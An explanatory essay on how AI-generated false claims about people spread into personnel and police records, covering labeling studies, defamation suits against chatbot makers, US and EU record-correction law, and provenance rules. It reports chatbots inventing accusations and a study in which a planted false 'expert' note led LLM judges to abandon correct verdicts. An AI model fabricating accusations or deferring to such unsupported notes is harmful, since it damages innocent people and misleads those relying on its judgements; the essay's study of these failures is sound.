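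The most obvious answer is to label generated text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults considered text less accurate when it had an AI label, but that the label had limited other effects. Labels don't always lower trust. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, people who knew how each summary had been written gave all three kinds higher average trust ratings than people who had to guess. The difference was tiny for fully generated summaries (0.54 versus 0.51 on a scale from −2 to 2) and larger for edited ones (0.83 versus 0.28).

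Reducing people's trust in generated text is an improvement only if they mainly lose trust in the false statements. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment on claims illustrated with images, some of which were AI-generated and labelled as such. The labels reduced belief in false claims, but they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. Participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images, which had no label.

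This last result resembles the implied truth effect, in which people find unlabelled items more credible when other items carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after participants hear how the labelling works. In a personnel file, an unlabelled claim from a chatbot could therefore look more reliable because the entry above it has a label. Staff who add labels from memory are likely to miss some. They also have a reason to leave labels off. In 13 experiments cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, people who disclosed their use of AI lost others' trust.

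### Warnings that a confession is fake

The label "AI wrote this" leaves open whether a statement is true. A warning that the evidence is fake is stronger, and people who see it should ignore the evidence completely. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people do so, using videos in which an invented person seemed to confess to something.

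In their second experiment, a local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3, definitely not guilty, to +3, definitely guilty, with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by background noise gave an average of −0.29. Those who saw the fake confession without a warning gave 2.14, and those who had first read that this video was a deepfake gave 0.62. The warning thus removed about 63% of the video's effect:

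(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63

The remaining effect appeared even among participants who said they believed the warning. When the same warning was wrongly attached to the unaltered video with a real actor, it reduced the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* later reported that undermining a witness's credibility did not strengthen the warning on a fake witness statement.

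John Carter was invented for the experiment, so participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The second experiment also used small groups of 34 to 48 people. If the effect carries over to files, labeling an accusation false would protect an applicant less than removing it from what the interview panel reads.

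### Two reviewers and 200 false claims

Organisations often respond to errors by adding a second reviewer. The value of doing so depends heavily on whether that person checks the file or relies on the first reviewer's approval. Suppose 200 of 10,000 files contain a false claim. If the reviewers catch shares c₁ and c₂ of the false claims that reach them, the number left is

200 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

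The first reviewer catches 60% of the 200 false claims, or 120, and leaves 80. A second reviewer who mostly defers to the first might open the other 9,880 files and catch only 10% of the remaining false claims, or 8. Two people would then have approved each of the 72 files that are still wrong. A second reviewer who works independently and catches 60% would find 48 and leave 32.

These rates are assumptions, and 32 is optimistic even for a reviewer who never defers. Some false claims are harder to catch than others, and the first reviewer has already removed many of the easy ones. If each reviewer catches 90% of 100 easy claims and 30% of 100 hard ones, an average of 60%, the first leaves 10 easy claims and 70 hard ones. The second leaves 1 easy claim and 49 hard ones, or 50 in all. To do better, the second reviewer needs a different method or source, such as calling the former employer instead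 of rereading the same file.

Reviewers also question true statements. If two reviewers check 9,800 accurate files in turn, and each wrongly flags 2% of the files they see, the first flags 196 and the second flags 192 of the rest. These errors would be tolerable if a flag led to a phone call, but not if it led to a rejection.

### Using a model as the checker

A model doesn't get tired after forty files, and the first reviewer's verdict can be hidden from it. But if it sees that verdict, it may defer to it much as a person would. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of other programs' work. The judges could run code, query databases and open files, so they could check the results themselves.

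The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without help. They then added one sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This note was false whenever the first verdict was correct. It led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, still led them to reverse about 10%.

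In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly found a fault. Brown and colleagues found that in 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude models, the judge had likewise gathered the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it. The two other models more often stopped looking too soon or invented support for the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes led judges to fail good work more easily than to pass bad work. That difference would work against an applicant with an unfounded flag.

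The researchers tried several remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Harmful changes" are verdicts that the note changed from correct to wrong, and "helpful changes" are verdicts that it changed from wrong to correct.

| Remedy | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
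| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass to overturn unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

A simple instruction worked best, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that judges should weigh earlier verdicts against the evidence rather than ignore them. When a model is the second reviewer, it would be safer to record its verdict before showing it the note. A person could then look at any disagreement. People can also be asked to decide first, but this is easier to enforce with software.

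In the example of 200 false claims, suppose a model would catch 60% of the remaining 80 on its own. If notes saying that the files were clear overturned 18% of its correct findings, it would catch about 49% and miss 41 claims. If they overturned 40%, it would miss 51. In both cases it would miss fewer than the deferential human reviewer in the example, though the rates come from software tasks and may not apply to statements about people.

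Using several different models can also help catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also increase as more systems reviewed a file.

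All seven errors that every system missed were ones Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Office records lose information in the same way when someone drops a "reportedly" or a source. A model can check a claim against a court record if the file links to it. But if the file contains only "integrity flag: yes", the model has nothing to check it against, and a human reviewer would have to find the recruiter and ask what the flag meant.

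## Court cases and legal duties of accuracy, notice and correction

The law can sometimes make an organisation explain a flag like the one in Helen Marsh's file. People can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation, and in some situations they can demand to see a record, dispute it and have it corrected. Defamation suits also provide evidence about readers, because the person suing usually has to show that somebody else received the statement, and the defendant has good reason to ask whether that reader believed it.

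### Whether readers believed the statement

Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone, made to at least one other person, that harms their reputation. In the United States the plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

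In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this. Riehl was sceptical from the start, found within about 90 minutes that the claim was false, and did not publish it.

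Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before a trial. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the judge gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, through either negligence or actual malice. Third, he could not recover damages, partly because he admitted that the answer had not harmed him. Riehl's doubts support the first and third reasons, but the second would have stood even if Riehl had believed the answer.

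He was also an unusual reader. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that ChatGPT had warned him it could not open the document, that he already knew it sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", and that he had the real complaint to check against. A recruiter who asks a chatbot about a stranger rarely has any of these advantages. The case is good evidence that a sceptical person with the source at hand can stop a false claim, but it is weak evidence about how other readers would respond.

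Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that its customers believed a false statement about it. The company noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024 and sued Google in March 2025, in a case called *LTL LED v. Google*. Minnesota had never sued Wolf River, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports the company's account that former customers had searched on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales.

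If this is true, several readers separately acted on a generated statement at a cost to the company, which is more than the MacIsaac case shows. But the evidence is the company's account of what customers told it, and a customer who had found a cheaper installer might also have given the search result as a reason. The wording of the output is uncertain too. Haynes Boone quotes an output saying the company was "currently facing" a lawsuit, while the customers described a settlement. Google's summaries can vary between searches, so both versions may have existed, and it may be impossible to find out what each customer read.

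The size of the loss is also in dispute. Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is less than 1% of the $110 million to $210 million the company claims. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026, and it was still at the pre-trial stage in February.

In another suit, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sought $25 million from Microsoft because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. After describing the educator, Bing added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, which is private, so the public may never learn whether anyone believed the statement.

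### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including accusations of sexual assault and claims of criminal convictions. Starbuck alleges that they are all false, and Google does not contend that any is true. Google argues that he has not shown who received them, and that its warnings would have kept a reasonable person from relying on them.

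In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Under the lenient test he applied, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations for the time being and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The judge therefore made no finding that any reader believed the statements or that Google was at fault.

Starbuck gives fairly little detail about who read the chatbots' statements. He alleges that his children and colleagues received them, that a woman asked him whether the assault accusations were true, and that someone else "expressed belief" that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He has not named these last two people, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would eventually have to give evidence. Quinn Emanuel adds that, according to the complaint, a mothers' group relied on the statements when deciding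 whether to support his business ventures.

Starbuck also alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a number that Google's own AI allegedly gave in answer to a question. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the chatbot about its audience but not about him. Adams replied that the system might have tracked its users and counted them correctly, and that a judge could not assume otherwise at this stage.

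The figure of 2.8 million is itself an AI-generated claim, and it now appears in a published court opinion. Adams carefully attributed it, but a reporter summarizing the opinion could easily write that Google had sent falsehoods to 2.8 million people, and a reader would think the court had found this.

The 22 statements date from August to October 2025. They do not include answers from 2023 by Bard, an earlier chatbot, that linked Starbuck to a white supremacist and argued for his execution. Starbuck uses those answers only as evidence that Google knew it had a problem, but Claims Journal (2026), in its coverage of the ruling, reported that Google could be liable for them.

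Google relied on the Walters judgment, in which the judge considered whether Riehl believed the claim. Adams held that Delaware law does not require proof of belief, and also that Walters lost on evidence of a kind nobody had yet gathered in Starbuck's case. So even if Starbuck wins, the verdict may not establish that readers relied on the statements. Testimony from the two unnamed people would be better evidence of that than the verdict.

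The timing of his complaints could matter more to the outcome. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible might have read them and done nothing. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts traditionally judge fault at the moment of publication. That rule protects a newspaper that learns of a mistake after printing it, but it gives a chatbot's operator less protection because the chatbot may repeat the statement to the next person who asks.

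An earlier suit by Starbuck against Meta used the same theory about warnings, but it ended in a settlement in August 2025.

| Case | Latest known stage | Alleged about readers | Found by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won, May 2025 | The false answer damaged Walters's reputation | The only recipient did not believe it |
| LTL LED v. Google | Pre-trial in Minnesota, February 2026 | Customers cancelled contracts | Nothing yet |
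| Starbuck v. Google | Free to proceed after the ruling of July 2026 | Two people asked about or believed the claims; a group relied on them | Only that the allegations are sufficient to continue |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 | Bing presented an educator as a terrorist | Nothing public |

### How US consumer reporting law works

A defamation suit comes after the damage, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, is meant to catch errors before someone loses a job or a loan because of them. The senator who introduced it described a company with files on 45 million people, full of remarks about drinking, affairs and morals that investigators had collected largely from neighbours. Those files had the same weakness as Marsh's: lenders and employers treated hearsay as information, and the people it described never saw it.

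The Act applies only to a "consumer report", which has three elements. A consumer reporting agency must communicate the information. The information must bear on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. And it must be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance or employment, or for certain other purposes. The second element is broad and would easily cover "linked to an expenses inquiry". The first is usually the hardest to establish.

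A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for money or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". Most disputes about new technology start with how this definition and the definition of a consumer report depend on each other. Text is a consumer report only if it comes from an agency, and a company is an agency only if it intends to supply such reports.

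An agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so it can issue a false report without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable. It must take more care with public records that could keep someone from getting a job. It generally may not report adverse information more than seven years old, except criminal convictions.

The rules on notice are strictest for jobs. Before ordering a report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission. If the employer then intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send the applicant a copy and a description of their rights. An applicant whose report wrongly includes another person's conviction can therefore dispute it before being rejected. Lenders and insurers can give notice after the decision, so a borrower with the same error has to ask the lender to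 reconsider a refusal.

Anyone can ask an agency for their file, including the sources of the information, and dispute what is wrong. The agency must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify. It must also tell employers who received the report in the previous two years, but only if the person knows enough to ask.

### Three ways of getting a generated claim

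Copying a chatbot's answer is the easiest way to put an unsupported claim in a file, and it may also be the least regulated. An employer who types an applicant's name into a chatbot probably falls outside the Act. The employer isn't supplying reports to third parties, so the only possible agency is the company that runs the chatbot. That company charges money, and its system can assemble information about millions of people. But a plaintiff would have to show that it does this in order to furnish consumer reports, and the company can argue that the same product writes code and plans holidays. If that argument succeeds, the applicant has no right to advance notice, a copy or an investigation.

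A vendor that sells employers a generated profile of an applicant is much closer to the companies Congress had in mind. In 2024 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, explained that a company providing scores to employers could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it used data from any source other than the employer receiving the score. FindLaw reports that the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025 and describes the position since then as a legal grey area. The withdrawal left the Act unchanged but removed an official interpretation that plaintiffs could cite.

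An older decision, described in Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a* (2015), favours vendors. A LinkedIn feature found people who had worked at the same places as an applicant, and a magistrate judge held that its results were not consumer reports. The comparison with a generated profile is imperfect, because the feature helped employers find people to ask about an applicant, whereas a generated profile describes the applicant directly.

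The law is clearest for a background screening company that uses a model to classify court records, because the company is a consumer reporting agency with or without the model. As the consumer lawyer Daniel Cohen argues in Bloomberg Government, duties under the Act can apply whether a recruiter, a rule engine or a machine learning model makes the decision. If the model files a dropped charge under "guilty", the legal question is whether the company's checks on the model were reasonable. The company would struggle to show that they were if it had never compared a sample of the model's categories with the court entries.

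A false entry may not support a claim for damages if nobody has sent it to a third party. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, after comparing only first and last names. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the inaccurate files only for the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a third party in the relevant period. It compared the other people's files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer and never sent.

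| Situation | Is there probably an agency? | What the applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Employer asks a general chatbot | Probably not | Probably nothing under the Act |
| Vendor sells a generated profile | Arguable; the point at issue in *Kistler* | Notice, a copy and an investigation, if it is an agency |
| Screening company uses a model internally | Yes | Notice, a copy and an investigation |

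### Kistler v. Eightfold

On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large employers. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), they allege violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a similar California statute and the state's unfair competition law. They also want to represent other applicants.

Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal through a web address containing Eightfold's name. She got no interview. She alleges that nobody told her about a report, asked her permission or gave her a chance to correct anything.

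The complaint describes a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs, relying largely on a blog post by an Eightfold engineer, say that a language model first compares the job description with the applicant's résumé. The software then works out further features, such as overlapping skills, the applicant's likely future job titles and the chance that the person would join such a company. Finally, it combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past candidate-job pairings with known outcomes.

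The central dispute is where the information comes from. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold adds data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, keeps applicants' data for later use, and infers traits such as attitudes and intelligence. They base much of this on the company's privacy policy and marketing. But a policy that permits a company to use outside data does not prove that it used any for a particular person. The plaintiffs make the allegation about Kistler's own score "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

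Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its software analyses information that applicants provide, for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The case had by then moved to a federal court in northern California (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). The July reply is the latest known step, and no ruling on the motion has come to light.

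If Eightfold is right about its sources, it has a reasonable case. An employer could read the same résumé and score it out of five without becoming a credit bureau, and it is not obvious that renting software to do so should change that. Even then, the plaintiffs can point out that the score depends on what the system learned from other people's careers. The withdrawn federal guidance supported them, since it treated collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm as possible "assembling". It is harder to decide whether using data about other people makes a score a report on Kistler than whether a vendor may scrape her social media.

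The National Law Review suggests that the court may have to consider another possible defence, an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person. The exemption would fit an employer's note that someone had missed an interview much better than it would fit a prediction built from other companies' data.

Kistler does not identify a false statement in her profile because, she says, she never saw the profile. Her case is therefore evidence about secrecy, but offers little evidence of how often such profiles are wrong. A win would bring notice and a right to dispute, but neither would help much against labels such as "team player" or "introvert", which Akin reports that the software allegedly gives people.

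### European rights over a record

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, whether or not the organisation counts as a reporting agency. This includes an employer that copies a chatbot's answer into an applicant's file. The UK kept largely the same rules after leaving the EU, so they would apply to the housing association that rejected Helen Marsh.

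Marsh can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15, along with "any available information" about its source, and she can demand correction under Article 16. While the association checks a disputed entry, Article 18 lets her require it to stop using the entry for most purposes. If the association corrects the flag, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, including the recruitment agency, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. She can also ask who those recipients are.

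In principle, this deals with the copies that survived in the example, but it has practical weaknesses. "Any available information" is little help if the recruiter never recorded that the claim came from a chatbot. An association that kept no list of recipients may plead disproportionate effort, so its poor records would strengthen its excuse. It might also argue that the flag is accurate because it records only that somebody had a concern. Marsh would answer that every reader took "yes" to mean more than that.

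Article 19 still goes further than American law in that the duty to tell past recipients arises automatically once the organisation has made the correction. A US agency has to tell them only if the person asks and says which ones.

A separate EU directive covers the police and other criminal justice authorities. Article 7 requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. They must also take reasonable steps to avoid passing on inaccurate data, and if they do pass it on, they must notify the recipients without delay. UK law has an equivalent rule. It would not have covered the invented West Ham match, which was not information about an identifiable person, but the chief constable's "professional assumption" about officer numbers is the kind of statement the rule is meant to separate from fact.

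The rule fits chatbots awkwardly because a generated claim that someone has a conviction is neither a fact an officer has established nor the officer's own assessment. The directive's preamble offers a sensible way to handle such claims. For witness statements in court proceedings, accuracy depends on whether the person made the statement, not on whether the statement is true. By analogy, the entry "Copilot produced this claim, and nobody has checked it" would be accurate, but it would become false if it left out that Copilot was the source.

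### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in making a decision that significantly harms someone. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. An explanation that mentioned an "integrity flag" would at least have given Marsh something to dispute.

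This right applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these uses until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not give Article 86 a new date, but it would also delay the article that defines which systems are high-risk. If this were adopted, an employer could argue that there is not yet any high-risk system for a rejected applicant to ask about. It is also less clear whether the right covers a recruiter who uses an ordinary chatbot on her own initiative, since its maker may not have intended it for hiring.

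The GDPR gives some protection against fully automated decisions, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The reasoning could extend to a match score that determines which applications a recruiter opens. It may not help an applicant if a person considered the chatbot's claim before rejecting them.

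### How regulators have handled false chatbot statements

European regulators have mainly treated chatbots' false statements about people as a problem for the developers. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers. Access returned the next month after OpenAI made several changes. One let people request the deletion of false information about them, which OpenAI said it was technically unable to correct at the time.

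noyb's complaint of 2024 about a wrong date of birth, described earlier, met a similar answer. Its later complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false murder story, adjust its model and pay a fine. The request shows the limits of treating a model as though it were a file. A personnel department can open Marsh's record and change one word, but a developer cannot find a single stored sentence about Holmen and correct it. A filter can keep the sentence from appearing, although a differently worded question may get around it.

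In May 2024 a task force of European regulators concluded that warning users about ChatGPT's errors helps them interpret its answers but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. Users are likely to take the answers as accurate anyway, including those about individuals. This was a preliminary common view, not a binding decision on any individual complaint.

Even if a regulator made the developer block a claim, other organisations would remain responsible for the copies in their own records, and the person would need to make a separate request to each.

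### What disclaimers can and cannot do

Developers have a fair argument for disclaimers. A chatbot answers so many questions that nobody could check each answer in advance, and the user is often the only person who knows how an answer will be used. A warning puts that user on notice. In Walters's case, the warning and other clues alerted the journalist, who responded as a careful reader should. If courts ignored such warnings, developers might make their chatbots refuse all questions about living people, including harmless ones about a councillor's voting record.

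The most effective warning in that case was ChatGPT's message to Riehl that it could not read the document he wanted summarised, which gave him a reason to distrust that particular answer. A permanent notice about possible mistakes appears under correct and incorrect answers alike, so it has the same weakness as the "unverified" tag in Kwon's experiments.

General warnings may also become less effective as chatbots improve. The lawyer Nataly Tedone argues on Inforrm, a media law blog, that users who trust AI more will tend to treat its answers as authoritative despite any disclaimer. A judge who asks how a reasonable reader would understand an answer might then rule differently from the Georgia court. Tedone notes that in England and Wales a claimant must also show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult if only one sceptical person saw the statement.

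A German court has given warnings less weight. In May 2026, in a case brought by publishing companies, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* explains that searching for one of the companies with the word "scam" produced a summary beginning "Yes", and that the system had confused the claimants with other companies.

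Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, reporting for Deutsche Welle, writes that the judges rejected this because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final. The two courts considered different products and applied different law. Riehl was arguing with a chatbot that kept contradicting itself, while someone who searches for a publisher sees a single, confidently worded paragraph.

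Google asked the Delaware court to take its warnings into account, but Adams left the question open because there was no evidence yet of their wording or of whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them.

All of these arguments concern the first reader. The recruiter copied "expenses inquiry" into Marsh's file without the warning. The hiring manager and the interview panel never saw the warning, so they can't be expected to have been careful because of it. Ashley MacIsaac raised this point in his suit when he argued that Google should have foreseen that people would repeat its summary, but he ended the suit before any court decided the matter.

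The developer's best reply is that whoever removes the warning should be responsible for the result. Quinn Emanuel agrees that anyone who republishes a generated falsehood may face a defamation claim, and expects fault to be easier to prove against users than against developers. The user's account may still contain the question, the answer and its warning, which could show that a recruiter had reason to doubt the claim and passed it on as fact. This record would help Marsh only if the recruiter's chat history still existed when she asked for her file, and if the file indicated that there had been a chat.

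## Record-keeping rules that keep a claim marked as unverified

An employer can make it a rule to save the chat and mention it in the file. Rules like this can apply from the moment someone wants to save a claim about a person until the last copy is gone. They are listed below in the order they would apply to a claim like the one about Helen Marsh.

### Keeping unsourced claims out

An employer can refuse to file any claim about a person unless the claim has a source that somebody else could find, such as a link, a document or a named person who can be contacted. Under this rule, the recruiter would have asked the chatbot which report "reportedly" referred to, and would not have saved the claim if the chatbot couldn't identify one.

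This stops many invented claims but is much less effective against mistaken identity, because a chatbot with web access could have linked to a real article about the other Helen Marsh. The source therefore also has to match the applicant on something besides the name, such as a town or an employer.

These rules keep some true claims out of the file. A former colleague may know about a theft but refuse to give a name. A recruiter who can't write down a suspicion may mention it in conversation instead, where record-keeping rules don't apply.

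Experimental support for exclusion is weak. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested a very small language model on 32 invented cases about matters such as whether someone had agreed to disclose information. They asked each question twice, with the answer options in a different order. When every entry had a label showing its source, the model got 45 of 64 answers right. After they added five copies of a summary that contradicted the original entry, each labelled as an assistant's work, the score fell to 32, the same as guessing.

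Removing the summaries before the model read the file was certain to keep the score at 45, because the model then received exactly the same text as before. The model was also poor, since its answer changed with the order of the options in 19 of the 32 cases. The pilot illustrates why excluding summaries is safer than labeling them, since a reader can ignore a label, but it doesn't show how often a larger model would do so.

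### Storing the original wording

A file should record a claim in its source's own words, with any summary beside them, so that later readers don't mistake the summary for the evidence. If the recruiter's "expenses inquiry" had appeared next to "reportedly linked to", readers could have seen that it was shorthand. Kwon's tests indirectly support keeping the original, because memory products that rewrote messages left out who was speaking and often the doubt expressed. Keeping the original also makes files longer and adds personal data, sometimes about other people the chatbot mentioned.

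California applies a similar rule to its police. *SB 524* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that software can produce the first draft of a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The bill added *Penal Code section 13663*, which requires a police agency to keep that draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and what footage it worked from. The report must name each AI program used and include a fixed sentence disclosing that AI wrote all or part of it. An officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.

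Under the law, the draft also does not count as an officer's statement, so the agency keeps the generated text without treating it as anyone's testimony. This is a sensible way to store an unverified claim.

In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill, arguing that police narratives too often "become the default truth". EFF, a digital rights group, complained that finished reports don't show which parts the software wrote, and expected the first drafts to help defence lawyers and judges identify those parts. An agency could also compare the drafts with the signed reports to count how often officers changed anything.

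The law covers only software that drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It probably wouldn't cover an officer who asked Copilot about a team's previous matches and typed the answer into a report, so it might not have caught the West Midlands error. The signature also applies to the whole report, so a reader still can't tell which sentences describe what the officer saw and which the officer only found plausible.

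### What the PROV standard records

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where information came from. It defines three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a sentence. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

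A PROV record uses links to show where information came from. For Marsh, it could show that the flag derives from the recruiter's note, the note from a chatbot's answer, and the answer from a search on 3 March. It could also mark one text as a quotation or revision of another, and identify a primary source if there was one. Someone who opened the "yes" flag could follow the links back to the chat and see that they ended there.

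PROV has no standard field for whether a claim is true or has been checked. Moreau and Missier leave that judgement to the people who use the record. Their definition of an entity includes imaginary things, so an invented conviction can have a complete and accurate history. Many details are optional, including when an activity used an entity. An employer can add a field for verification status, but another employer's software may not be able to interpret it.

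A link also doesn't mean that the earlier text supports the later one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing how AI agents reach their results, separates influence from support. A false entry in a program's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets catalogued in the survey tested the whole chain of provenance. PROV is an established way to record a claim's history, but recording the complete history doesn't verify the claim.

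### Recording whether anyone has checked

A verification status needs at least four values: not checked, checked but not confirmed, confirmed, and found false. A yes/no field like the one for Marsh's flag can't represent all four. The checker's name, the date of the check and the document consulted go beside the status.

Some newsrooms have a rule that AI-generated text is unverified by default. In 2023 the news agency AP told its staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material" and to apply their usual sourcing standards. Nobody has to remember to add a warning, because the text counts as unverified until a journalist checks it. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) summarises the agency's newer rules, which allow AI for early research, transcription and document summaries but not as a substitute for verifying sources. They also require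 a journalist to review all output, which is vaguer than the 2023 wording because a journalist can review a paragraph just by reading it for sense.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) points out that news organisations write these rules for themselves. A written rule shows only what managers want. Studies of the rules also go out of date quickly. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of such studies, warns that newsrooms may have changed their policies since they were studied.

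British police forces grade intelligence with the 3x5x2 scheme. One grade describes the source as reliable, untested or not reliable. A second describes the information as known directly to the source, known indirectly but corroborated, known indirectly without corroboration, impossible to assess, or suspected to be false. A third code sets the conditions for sharing. Grading the source and the information separately is useful because a reliable source can pass on gossip.

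A single source grade for "Copilot" would often mislead people, because a chatbot's reliability depends so much on the question. For the invented West Ham match, "untested" and "nobody can assess it" would have been reasonable initial grades. But grading helps only if the claim goes through it, and some of the information in that police report had bypassed validation.

A status field also encourages people to tick boxes without checking. If forty files each contain three claims that take ten minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours, and a recruiter without that time can tick "confirmed" 120 times in a few minutes. A wrong "confirmed" is worse than a blank because readers follow it, as the models in LaunderBench nearly always did with wrong labels. Requiring the recruiter to name the document makes a false tick riskier for them and lets a manager test a sample. It would be better still to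 accept that most claims will stay "not checked" and make sure that an unchecked claim can't count against anyone.

### Requiring an independent source

Before an adverse action, the employer should need a source that does not derive from the one already in the file. Software can help by tracing entries back to where they started. Alpay and Alpay define the starting points, or roots, like this:

roots(entry) = the entry itself, if it derives from no other entry

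roots(entry) = the combined roots of the entries it derives from, otherwise

In Marsh's case, the flag, the panel's summary, the manager's email and the agency's copy all lead back to the chatbot's answer. Because the four entries have only one root, the rule would have blocked a rejection based on them. However, the count of roots is accurate only if every link is recorded. If the agency's copy has no link to the flag, it will look like a second root. Two separate roots can also share an error, for instance if two people heard the same rumour and each wrote it down.

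Kwon's experiment with a staff directory supports this rule, but few accusations can be checked against anything like a directory, and some true ones have only one witness. An employer hiring someone to work with children might reasonably pause an appointment while it looks for more evidence, but even a pause can cause an innocent applicant to lose the job.

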